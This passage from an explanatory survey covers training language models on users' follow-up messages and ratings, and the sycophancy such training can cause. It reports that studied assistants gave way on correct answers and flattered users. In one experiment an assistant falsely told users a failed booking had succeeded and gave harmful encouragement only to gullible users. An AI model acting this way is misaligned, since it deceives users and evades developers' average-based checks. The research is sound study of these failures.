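In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants YES or NO as the answer. The assistant replies "YES, water is wet." and the user writes, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose, for illustration, that the comma after YES has a probability of 0.6 without the complaint in the prompt and 0.05 with it. The comma's signal is $\log(0.05/0.6)\approx -2.5$, so training makes it much less likely. If YES goes from 0.90 to 0.95, its signal is only +0.05. The word "wet" may also have a signal close to zero, because it is the obvious way to continue "YES, water is" with or without the complaint. In that case, most of the penalty falls on the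 comma, where the response should have stopped.

The update also has an interpretation in terms of KL divergence. Suppose the only alternative to the comma is to end the response, and that the complaint raises the probability of ending from 0.4 to 0.95. Ending has a signal of +0.87. Averaged over what the original policy would do, the signal is $0.6\times(-2.48)+0.4\times 0.87\approx -1.1$, which is minus the KL divergence between the two distributions. Training reduces this divergence at every token:

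$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_l D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y^{<l})\,\big\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot\mid x,u,y^{<l})\big)$$

The bar means the update treats the hindsight probabilities as a fixed target. Training one model to match another's output probabilities is called distillation. This method is a form of self-distillation because both sets of probabilities come from the same model.

### What 14,000 conversations taught four models

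Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on WildFeedback, a selection of about 20,000 WildChat conversations that show signs of feedback, such as dissatisfaction or a request for changes. They kept the roughly 14,000 conversations that had follow-up messages, around 50,000 follow-ups in total. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the responses, so the models in training learned from criticism of other models' mistakes.

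The researchers tested each model before and after training. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use language-model judges to compare responses, IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. All scores are percentages.

| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | ArenaHard (maths and coding) | ArenaHard (creative writing) | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
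| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most of the gains are small. The largest was 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which the researchers also used to choose the learning rate. The same model lost 1.2 points on maths and coding. The researchers suggest that the method works best when a model can interpret follow-ups reliably, and that smaller models get a weaker or less stable signal.

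Ordinary fine-tuning on the responses in the logs reduced Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%, so the improvement doesn't come from imitating them. The choice of conversations also mattered. With a random sample of WildChat of the same size, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval instead of 2.6, and lost 0.6 points on maths and coding.

Many follow-ups in a random sample have nothing to do with the previous response. In the examples the researchers examined, these follow-ups produced signals near zero. If the assistant drafts an email and the user then asks for 27 × 4, the new question gives little reason to change the email.

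### Does the method serve the user's hidden preferences?

Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that, under idealised assumptions, the method optimises the user's own reward function, although the user never states it. The argument starts with how users choose their replies. Let $r(x,y,u)$ be the reward if the user answers response $y$ with message $u$, and let $p(u\mid x)$ be how likely the message is before anyone has seen the response. The model of the user is

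$$p(u\mid x,y)=\frac{p(u\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y,u)\big)}{Z(x,y)}$$

where $Z(x,y)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The argument also assumes that adding the message to the prompt changes the model's probabilities exactly as Bayes' rule would:

$$\pi(y\mid x,u)=\pi(y\mid x)\,\frac{p(u\mid x,y)}{p(u\mid x)}$$

Combining the two equations, taking logarithms and averaging over the user's possible replies gives

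$$\mathbb{E}_u\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,u)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]=r(x,y)-\log Z(x,y)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the average of $r(x,y,u)$, so it is the user's reward for the response. The left side is the average training signal for the whole response.

But unlike $Z(x)$ in DPO, $Z(x,y)$ depends on the response, so it doesn't cancel when comparing two responses. Suppose one report is better than another by the same amount whatever the manager writes back. Then $\log Z$ is higher by that amount for the better report, and both reports get the same signal. Under these assumptions, the method gives no signal for improvements that don't affect what users write.

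The assumption about Bayes' rule also fits badly with the YES-or-NO example. People mostly complain about extra words after receiving them, so Bayes' rule would make a wordy response *more* probable given the complaint. The language model makes it less probable because its prompt presents the complaint as guidance for a better answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues call their assumptions idealised and don't claim that models literally apply Bayes' rule, so the case that users benefit has to rest on tests.

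Hindsight could also discourage clarifying questions. Suppose the assistant asks the manager whether she wants gross or net figures, and she replies "Net." With that answer in its prompt, the model is less likely to ask the question. If the question's probability falls from 0.2 to 0.02, its signal is −2.3, and training penalises the question even though it was useful. The benchmarks in the table probably wouldn't reveal this, because they test only how well a model answers requests.

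### Feedback that follows the response step by step

In self-distillation, the form of the feedback affects which tokens are penalized. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a small model on hard mathematics problems. One version of the hindsight prompt contained a complete reference solution. Another contained a critique by a larger model with access to that solution. The larger model copied the correct steps of the small model's attempt word for word and rewrote the wrong ones.

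Averaged over 12 attempts per problem, the model trained on critiques solved 35.8% of the problems, the model trained on reference solutions solved 30.6%, and the model trained using GRPO with only a right-or-wrong reward solved 19.7%. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the test had only 30 problems and each figure comes from the saved version of the model that scored best on them.

The token signals suggest a reason for the difference. A reference solution usually differs from the model's attempt in approach and wording, so it lowered the probability of almost every token in the attempt, even when the attempt was correct. The critique sharply lowered probabilities near the error and mostly raised them elsewhere. But if the critique called a step correct without repeating it, the step's tokens still became less probable.

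A person who reads the follow-up "Net, not gross" knows exactly what to change. It is less precise as a training signal because few users repeat the parts of a response they are happy with, so some of the negative signal may spread to those parts.

### Rewriting responses and building user profiles

Jin and colleagues use users' follow-up messages to make preference pairs for DPO, an approach they call reinforcement learning from human interaction. It has two variants. In one, **user-guided rewrites**, the model revises a response with the user's follow-up in its prompt, and the revision is paired with the original as the preferred response. The researchers score both with a reward model and discard revisions that score lower than the original.

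**User-based rewards** are for requests that received no useful follow-up. A language model writes a short profile of the user from past conversations, noting, for example, that the user likes numbers and concrete evidence. The policy then writes 64 responses to a request, and a reward model scores them given the profile. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a DPO pair. In both variants, the training prompt also includes the profile.

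The policy was Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers replaced ChatGPT's responses in the WildChat conversations with new ones written by Llama, to avoid training on OpenAI's text. The users' complaints were therefore about a different response from the one in the training pair, which probably weakens the signal.

For the main test, OpenAI's o3 compared each model's responses with ChatGPT's original ones in the later conversations of 100 users. It judged which response each user would prefer, given that user's history. The table shows win rates for this test and for AlpacaEval.

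| Training | Users' own requests | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites that ignore the follow-up | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| User-guided rewrites | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without a user profile | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| User-based rewards | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Training on user-guided rewrites improved on the untrained model by 19.5 points on users' own requests. Training on rewrites that ignored the follow-up improved on it by 13.8 points, so the content of the follow-ups added 5.7 points. It added only 0.5 points on AlpacaEval, where there is no particular user to please. Similarly, user profiles helped most on personalisation, where including them in the reward raised the win rate from 52.7% to 61.0%.

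Ten people also each judged 50 responses, and preferred the models trained with the two variants to untrained Llama 73% and 74% of the time. They didn't compare these models with the versions trained without follow-ups or profiles, so the result doesn't show how much either contributed.

Jin and colleagues also tried feedback on reasoning. They had no suitable logs of real users, so they took 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems and simulated a user who pointed to the faulty step without correcting it. Training on rewritten solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, even though two of the tests were not mainly about mathematics. Pointing out where a response goes wrong can apparently help even if the user can't correct it.

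### Training a model to use corrections

These methods need a model that can use corrections, which models often do badly. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee et al., 2025) describes three common failures: the model repeats the mistake, damages something that was already right, or fixes the mistake and then makes a new one. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B answered difficult science questions and received written feedback from a language model that had the correct answer but did not reveal it. After nine rounds, Qwen had solved 46% of the questions. When a program instead edited the mistaken sentence, deleted the text that depended on it and let the model continue, the model solved 69%. The paper attributes much of the difference to the old mistakes that ordinary feedback leaves in the conversation.

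*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to make better use of feedback. The term "social meta-learning" refers to how children learn to learn from other people. Here, a "student" model tries to solve a problem in conversation with a "teacher" model, which gives guidance and can see the correct answer or the results of running the student's code. The student gets a reward if it reaches a valid solution within four turns, and the reward is larger for earlier solutions. GRPO reinforces the conversations that succeed. Only the student learns, and the teacher can be a frozen copy of the same model.

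Social meta-learning is meant to improve how the model responds to a correction, while self-distillation is meant to make the correction unnecessary next time.

The researchers trained Gemma-3-12B on 2,000 competition mathematics problems through multi-turn conversations. They compared it with a model trained on single responses with a similar number of attempts. The two were about equally good on the first turn, but the conversationally trained model improved more as the teacher gave more feedback. It kept improving for up to ten turns, although its training conversations had at most four.

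The ability to use feedback also transferred between subjects. After training on mathematics, the model's first attempts at programming problems were about as good as before, but it made better use of feedback based on test results. Training on programming likewise helped it use feedback in mathematics. This suggests the model learned something general about using feedback, not just more mathematics or programming.

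Cook and colleagues also used the mathematics tasks from Laban and colleagues' test, in which a simulated user reveals a problem piece by piece. The original model solved 62.7% of these problems, compared with 63.7% after single-response training and 69.9% after social meta-learning. All three models solved between 92% and 95% when they received the full problem at once, so most of the loss from splitting the problem remained even after social meta-learning.

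Conversational training alone did little to make the student ask questions. The researchers therefore added a stage of supervised fine-tuning before it, in which they replaced some of the student's wrong attempts with useful questions. To generate these questions, they showed the model the teacher's private information and asked it for an informative question. After both stages, the model was more than five times as likely to ask for clarification when given a problem in pieces, and it made far fewer premature attempts.

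The teacher in these experiments had the right answer or real test results, so trusting its feedback usually helped. Real users can be wrong, and a model trained this way might accept their mistakes too readily. Cook and colleagues tested only problems with checkable answers and a goal that stayed fixed.

### When follow-ups are a poor guide

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found much less benefit from real follow-ups. For conversations in which the user had expressed dissatisfaction, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new response, giving it either the original request alone or the request, the first response and the user's complaint. They then fine-tuned older 7-billion-parameter models to give the new response to the original request. The table shows their results with conversations from WildChat.

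| Model and test | Untrained | New responses from the request alone | New responses using the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 3.09 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna, WildBench | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildBench | −19.0 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the user's complaint improved results on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but worsened them on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users. It also worsened both models' results on WildBench when the training conversations came from another collection, LMSYS. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to infer what users want but don't say may make a model follow clear instructions less closely.

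In the sales example, for instance, the manager's first message didn't mention returns. A model trained to answer that message with net figures learns to apply her preference to everyone, but the next manager may want gross figures.

These results conflict less with Jin and colleagues' than they first appear to. Jin and colleagues gained 23.4 points on their user-based test with filtering by reward models, but only 2.5 points without it. Even with filtering, follow-ups added little on a general test. A reward model that reflects common tastes may also filter out a correction that was right for an unusual user.

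Developers also have trouble finding the feedback. On conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. Of the messages it picked out, 39% contained no feedback. Self-distillation avoids this step because it doesn't sort messages into types, but it still relies on the model to interpret each message correctly.

Many users don't write back, which can bias the data even if every message is honest and clear. Suppose 60 managers in 100 want gross figures, 40 want net, and the assistant always sends gross. The 60 get what they want and leave. Of the other 40, half ask for net figures and half give up. The log then contains 20 corrections in favour of net and none in favour of gross, so a model trained on it would learn to send net figures to everyone. Developers couldn't detect this mistake from a fixed log, but if they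 kept collecting conversations after each update, they would see complaints from the managers who want gross figures.

Users can also be wrong, or want something the assistant shouldn't provide. If the manager insists that a correct total is false and the model gives in, self-distillation will teach it to produce the false total before anyone objects. Praise has similar problems. In both datasets, Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised the assistant for not refusing inappropriate requests. Thumbs-up ratings can also reward answers for pleasing users. OpenAI used these ratings in training a 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it soon withdrew.

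The risk grows if an assistant keeps learning from each user. In another experiment by Kleine Buening and colleagues, simulated users wanted short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, a language-model judge preferred the adapted model to the original more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user's preference reversed, the model's style soon did too. An assistant that adapts this quickly could also learn harmful habits, and the researchers warn that people might deliberately steer it towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt as a possible safeguard, but did not test this.

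### Consent and privacy

WildChat users received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their conversations, but someone who uses an assistant at work may not expect the developer to train on her messages. Corrections can be especially revealing because people explain themselves in them. For example, the manager's complaint about net sales also disclosed how her company pays its regional heads. Even if she agrees to share her messages, the regional heads have not agreed to share that information.

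The methods expose users' private information in different ways. A simulator fitted to logs could reproduce private details in the messages it writes. Self-distillation trains only on the tokens of the assistant's responses, but a response may repeat what the user wrote earlier. User-guided rewrites can copy details from a complaint into the text the model learns to produce. User-based rewards require a written profile of each person, drawn from many conversations.

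Liu and colleagues raise concerns about privacy leakage and ask others to use their method only for research. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that training on user interactions requires transparency, consent and governance. Jin and colleagues leave privacy-preserving personalisation to future work, and none of the three groups tests a technical safeguard.

Developers could train only on conversations from people who have explicitly agreed, but they would need more than a few volunteers. Jin and colleagues found that training on data from 1,268 users worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten users. The people who agree may also differ from those who refuse. Companies with confidential sales figures have good reason to refuse, and if they do, the assistant would get few corrections from managers like the one in the example.

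## Why training on approval can make models agree too readily

Suppose the assistant reports that the northern region sold 4.2 million last quarter, and the manager replies, "That's wrong, it was 4.8." The database still shows 4.2 million. If the assistant apologises and changes the page, it is being sycophantic, which means affirming what the user believes or wants to hear when accuracy or sound judgment calls for something else. But if the manager had explained that the northern office sent in its missing sales this morning, the assistant should accept the correction. How often a model agrees is therefore a poor measure of sycophancy unless we also know when agreement was warranted.

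Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured four forms of it in five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2:

- **Biased feedback.** The assistants praised an argument, poem or mathematical solution more if the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and less if the user disliked it.
- **Giving way.** After a correct answer, the user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
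- **Biased answers.** A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%.
- **Repeating mistakes.** When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often analysed it under that name, although they could identify the real poet when asked.

When a model changes its answer under pressure, the change is a fault only if it goes from right to wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls such changes "regressive" and calls changes from wrong to right "progressive".

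An assistant can be sycophantic even when no factual claim is involved. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "social sycophancy" for excessive affirmation of a person's actions, perspective or self-image. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant answers "You did what's right for you", the assistant flatters the user even though it contradicts their literal statement.

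### What raters and reward models favoured

Developers had used human feedback to train all five assistants, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in people's comparisons of responses. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 qualities, and estimated how much each quality changed the chance that raters would prefer a response when the other qualities were equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. The effect was small, since no single quality changed the chance by more than about six percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

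Agreeing with the user conflicts with being truthful when the user is mistaken. The researchers used the reward model from Claude 2's training to score sycophantic and correct responses to 266 common misconceptions. The sycophantic response scored higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

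This was a severe test because each sycophantic response was the best of 4,096 according to another reward model. Some of the 95% probably also reflects a preference for detail, since the bare corrections gave no reasons. Human raters mostly chose the explained corrections too, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their errors seem to reflect difficulty in recognising a convincing wrong answer more than a wish for flattery.

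Optimizing against the reward model had mixed effects. Picking the best of up to 32 responses reduced two forms of sycophancy: biased answers and repeated mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback and repeated mistakes increased. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably also contribute.

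### How training enlarges a small tilt

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training will increase agreement with a false belief. They start from the KL-penalised solution, which multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. (Their β is the inverse of the penalty weight used here, so the formulas below are converted.)

For a given prompt, let $p$ be the probability that the starting model agrees with the user's false belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over its agreeing responses and $m_0$ the average over its correcting ones. After training, the probability of agreement is

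$$p'=\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

which is higher than $p$ exactly when $m_1>m_0$. Suppose the assistant initially accepts the manager's false total 30% of the time, agreement earns a reward of 1.0, correction earns 0.5, and β is 0.5.

| Response | Starting probability | Reward | $\exp(r/\beta)$ | Product | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the false total | 0.30 | 1.0 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 0.54 |
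| Corrects it | 0.70 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 1.90 | 0.46 |

A reward gap of 0.5 corresponds to 62% of raters preferring agreement. That modest majority is enough to make an assistant that usually corrects the manager do so less than half the time.

Training can also increase agreement when agreeing responses earn less on average than corrections. Suppose every correction still earns 0.5, but nine agreeing responses in ten earn 0 and the tenth, an unusually charming one, earns 2. Agreement now earns 0.2 on average. With a β of 5, training lowers agreement slightly, from 30% to 29%. With a β of 0.5, the exponential gives so much weight to the charming response that agreement rises to 50%. A developer who checked only average scores, or only a lightly trained model, would miss this increase.

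A model that is sure of the facts, whatever the user believes, is less affected. The change in agreement is

$$p'-p=\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

and $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the model almost never agrees. With the rewards in the table, an assistant that starts at 1% agreement ends at 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues say that confidence effectively eliminates the amplification, but this depends on how hard the training pushes. If β were 0.1, the odds of agreement would grow by a factor of 148, and the same assistant would go from 1% to 60%.

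### How raters' bias enters the reward

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one. They take the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing response in each pair, then average over pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly and the data are unlimited, agreement has the higher average reward exactly when this average is positive.

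Correction can have a higher average reward even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, 60% of raters prefer agreement, but in the tenth the agreeing response is so bad that 99% prefer the correction. The average reward difference between agreement and correction is then $0.9\times0.41-0.1\times4.60\approx-0.09$, which favors correction. Raters' strong rejection of the worst flattery can therefore outweigh their mild preference for agreement in the other pairs.

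Raters may choose agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that if shared mistakes matter much, the bias toward agreement should be stronger when people judge replies to their own messages. Anthropic's crowd workers did this, but OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT did not. The conjecture would also apply to most learning from users' own ratings and follow-up messages.

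One study tested how often real reward models favour agreement. For each question containing a false suggestion from the user, a model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-$N$ selection with the same reward models produced more agreement as $N$ grew, and on the rest it produced less.

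Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising on a given prompt is

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the table's example this is $0.5\times\log(7.39/2.72)=0.5$, which cancels the gap and leaves agreement at its original 30%, without reducing it. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among policies that don't increase agreement, the resulting one is closest to the ordinary RLHF result.

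The penalty also requires a program that can detect, during training, when a response agrees with a user who is wrong. Agreement is often implicit, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N selection less sycophantic.

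### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of excessive agreement in a commercial assistant followed a change in the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

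A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 0.5 higher than agreement, and user ratings score agreement 1.0 higher than a correction. If ratings make up 20% of the total, correction still leads by 0.2. At 40%, agreement leads by 0.1, and training starts to push the other way. (OpenAI has not published its actual weights, or an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.)

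OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, as one would expect if it had learned to please them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

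The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI first explained, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

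OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain models early, and explain known limitations when it announces updates.

### Learning which users to please

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), published five months before the GPT-4o update, examined the worst effects that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated ratings, using a method that learns from single responses marked good or bad and doesn't need pairs of responses. They repeated the training on new conversations until user satisfaction stopped rising.

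In one setting, an assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking software returned an error. Simulated users couldn't see the error, and they tended to give a poor rating when told about it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds, even though it had started from a model with safety training.

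Few real users would respond like this, so the researchers made most of the simulated users sensible. Only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot therapist. The chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when it was not told outright that a user was gullible.

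The ideal solution chooses the best policy for each prompt separately, which helps explain why such a small minority is enough. If a prompt contains signs that the user will reward encouragement, the reactions of the other 98% of users don't affect the policy for that prompt. Real training shares parameters across prompts, which might have prevented the model from distinguishing between users so finely, but in this experiment it did not. Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about who will judge its response.

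Two safeguards helped less than the researchers expected. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training set barely reduced the harmful encouragement, even when it made up 75% of the set. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice. The harmful models often scored no worse than the original model on Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests, and safety data improved their scores without fixing the behaviour.

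No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues wrote the rules by which harmful advice earned good ratings, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this would happen in practice. But it shows that a developer can't rule it out by checking average behaviour or average satisfaction.

### What agreement does to people's judgment

Before studying the effects on real people, Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models affirmed users' actions. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had decided that they were. The models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of these cases. The human figure is zero because of how the posts were chosen, so any adviser who sometimes disagreed with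 the forum would look more lenient than people. Still, the models endorsed 47% of a separate set of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

In three experiments, 2,405 participants received responses that either affirmed their side of a conflict or disapproved of it. Two experiments used written scenarios. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the effect of affirmation compared with disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

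| Outcome | Written scenarios | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 and +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 and −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote a letter to the other person. After disapproving responses, 75% of the letters contained an apology or admitted fault, compared with 50% after affirming ones. Yet people rated the affirming responses 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Training an assistant on these participants' thumbs-up ratings would have pushed it towards the responses that made them less willing to apologise.

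Whether the response was written in a warm or neutral style made no significant difference to how participants judged the conflict, and neither did telling them that the adviser was human. The experiments included no response that was neutral about the conflict itself, so they can't separate the harm done by affirmation from the good done by disapproval. Cheng and colleagues say that people often took attempts at neutrality as approval anyway. All the participants lived in the United States, and the experiments measured their intentions soon after the conversation rather than their later behavior.

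The effect may not extend to every kind of decision. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested chatbots made to be more sycophantic than any ordinary model it measured, and found that they did not polarise people's choices.

### Sources other than human raters

If raters were the main cause, their choices should favour agreement even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked this in three sets of human comparisons: HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data from crowd workers; Chatbot Arena, with votes by visitors to a public website; and Community Alignment, from raters in five countries. A language model graded how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Each figure is the percentage of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they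 preferred the less agreeable one.

| Data | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often greatest where agreement is appropriate. They say this weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. The Chatbot Arena figures fit that conclusion less well, because visitors favoured agreement most in the kind of case where it does harm.

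A weak preference among raters can also affect the trained model. In the HH-RLHF pairs where one response was more agreeable, raters chose that response 59% of the time. If the same preference applied to a false belief, training with a β of 0.5 would raise the model's agreement with it from 30% to about 47%. The researchers acknowledge that a model rewarded for agreeing with valid claims may learn to agree in general. They didn't train any models on these comparisons, so the size of that effect is unknown.

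Replacing human raters with a language-model judge may not solve the problem. In one experiment, researchers had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then used GRPO to train copies of a small Llama model on rubrics that emphasised either a value or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with rubrics that emphasised the value and 36.9% with those that emphasised its opposite. It was higher with the former for all 20 values, and the gap was still growing. But the researchers had picked these values because they expected them to cause trouble. When they chose 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

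Information about the user can increase agreement without any further training. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. Assistants that keep notes on their users, or are trained on user profiles as in Jin and colleagues' work, may therefore need to answer factual questions without the profile.

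### Current models and partial remedies

Tests of recent models give very different results. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), small and mid-sized models from 2025 and 2026 had failure rates at or near 0% on simple checks, such as whether they accept a false premise or retract an answer under pushback. The paper attributes this to the checks having become too easy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with prompts that are adapted to particular users and apply pressure such as flattery or hostility. Without user profiles, the models agreed inappropriately between 0.2% and 47.9% of the time.

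*FIGS* (2026) tested eight newer models in multi-turn conversations. The failure rate ranged from 26% for xAI's Grok 4.6 to 64% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five of the eight failed in about half the scenarios or more. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, failed in 27% of scenarios.

Newer models show little sign of steady improvement. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found no significant trend among models released since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) scored three generations of Gemini models on a five-point scale. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview averaged 1.42, while the generation between them scored worse.

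To counter sycophancy, developers can collect several opinions on each comparison, help raters check facts, or rebalance the data so that agreeing responses aren't favored mainly because most users in the data were right. Sharma and colleagues also improved an existing reward model simply by placing a request for truthful answers before each conversation it scored. Best-of-N selection with the modified model produced less sycophantic responses than selection with the original.

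The simplest remedy is to instruct the already trained assistant to put accuracy first. *FIGS* tested this on 390 scenarios where the model should resist the user and 110 where it should validate them, since people are sometimes right and sometimes need comfort. The table shows failure rates without and with the instruction.

| Model | Agreed when it should have resisted | Failed to validate when it should have |
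|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% → 7.4% | 5.5% → 41.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% → 3.1% | 0.9% → 15.5% |

The instruction removed most of the sycophancy but made both models in the table much colder. All eight models more often failed to give validation that was due, though for three the increase was not statistically significant. If sycophancy and withholding due validation are equally bad, the instruction helps either model in the table as long as fewer than about 60% of such conversations call for validation. That share is probably low when a manager disputes a sales total, and may be much higher when someone writes about a bereavement.

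## When people cannot tell whether the task was done

A manager can check a sales total in a report by querying the database, but she usually asked for the report because she has no time to do that, so she judges it by how it reads. The report's correctness, her belief about its correctness, and the score a reward model gives it are therefore three different quantities. Developers care about correctness, but they collect people's judgments and train on the reward model's score.

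Developers can usually detect over-optimisation by asking people what they think of the responses. That doesn't work if people's approval rises with the score while correctness stays the same.

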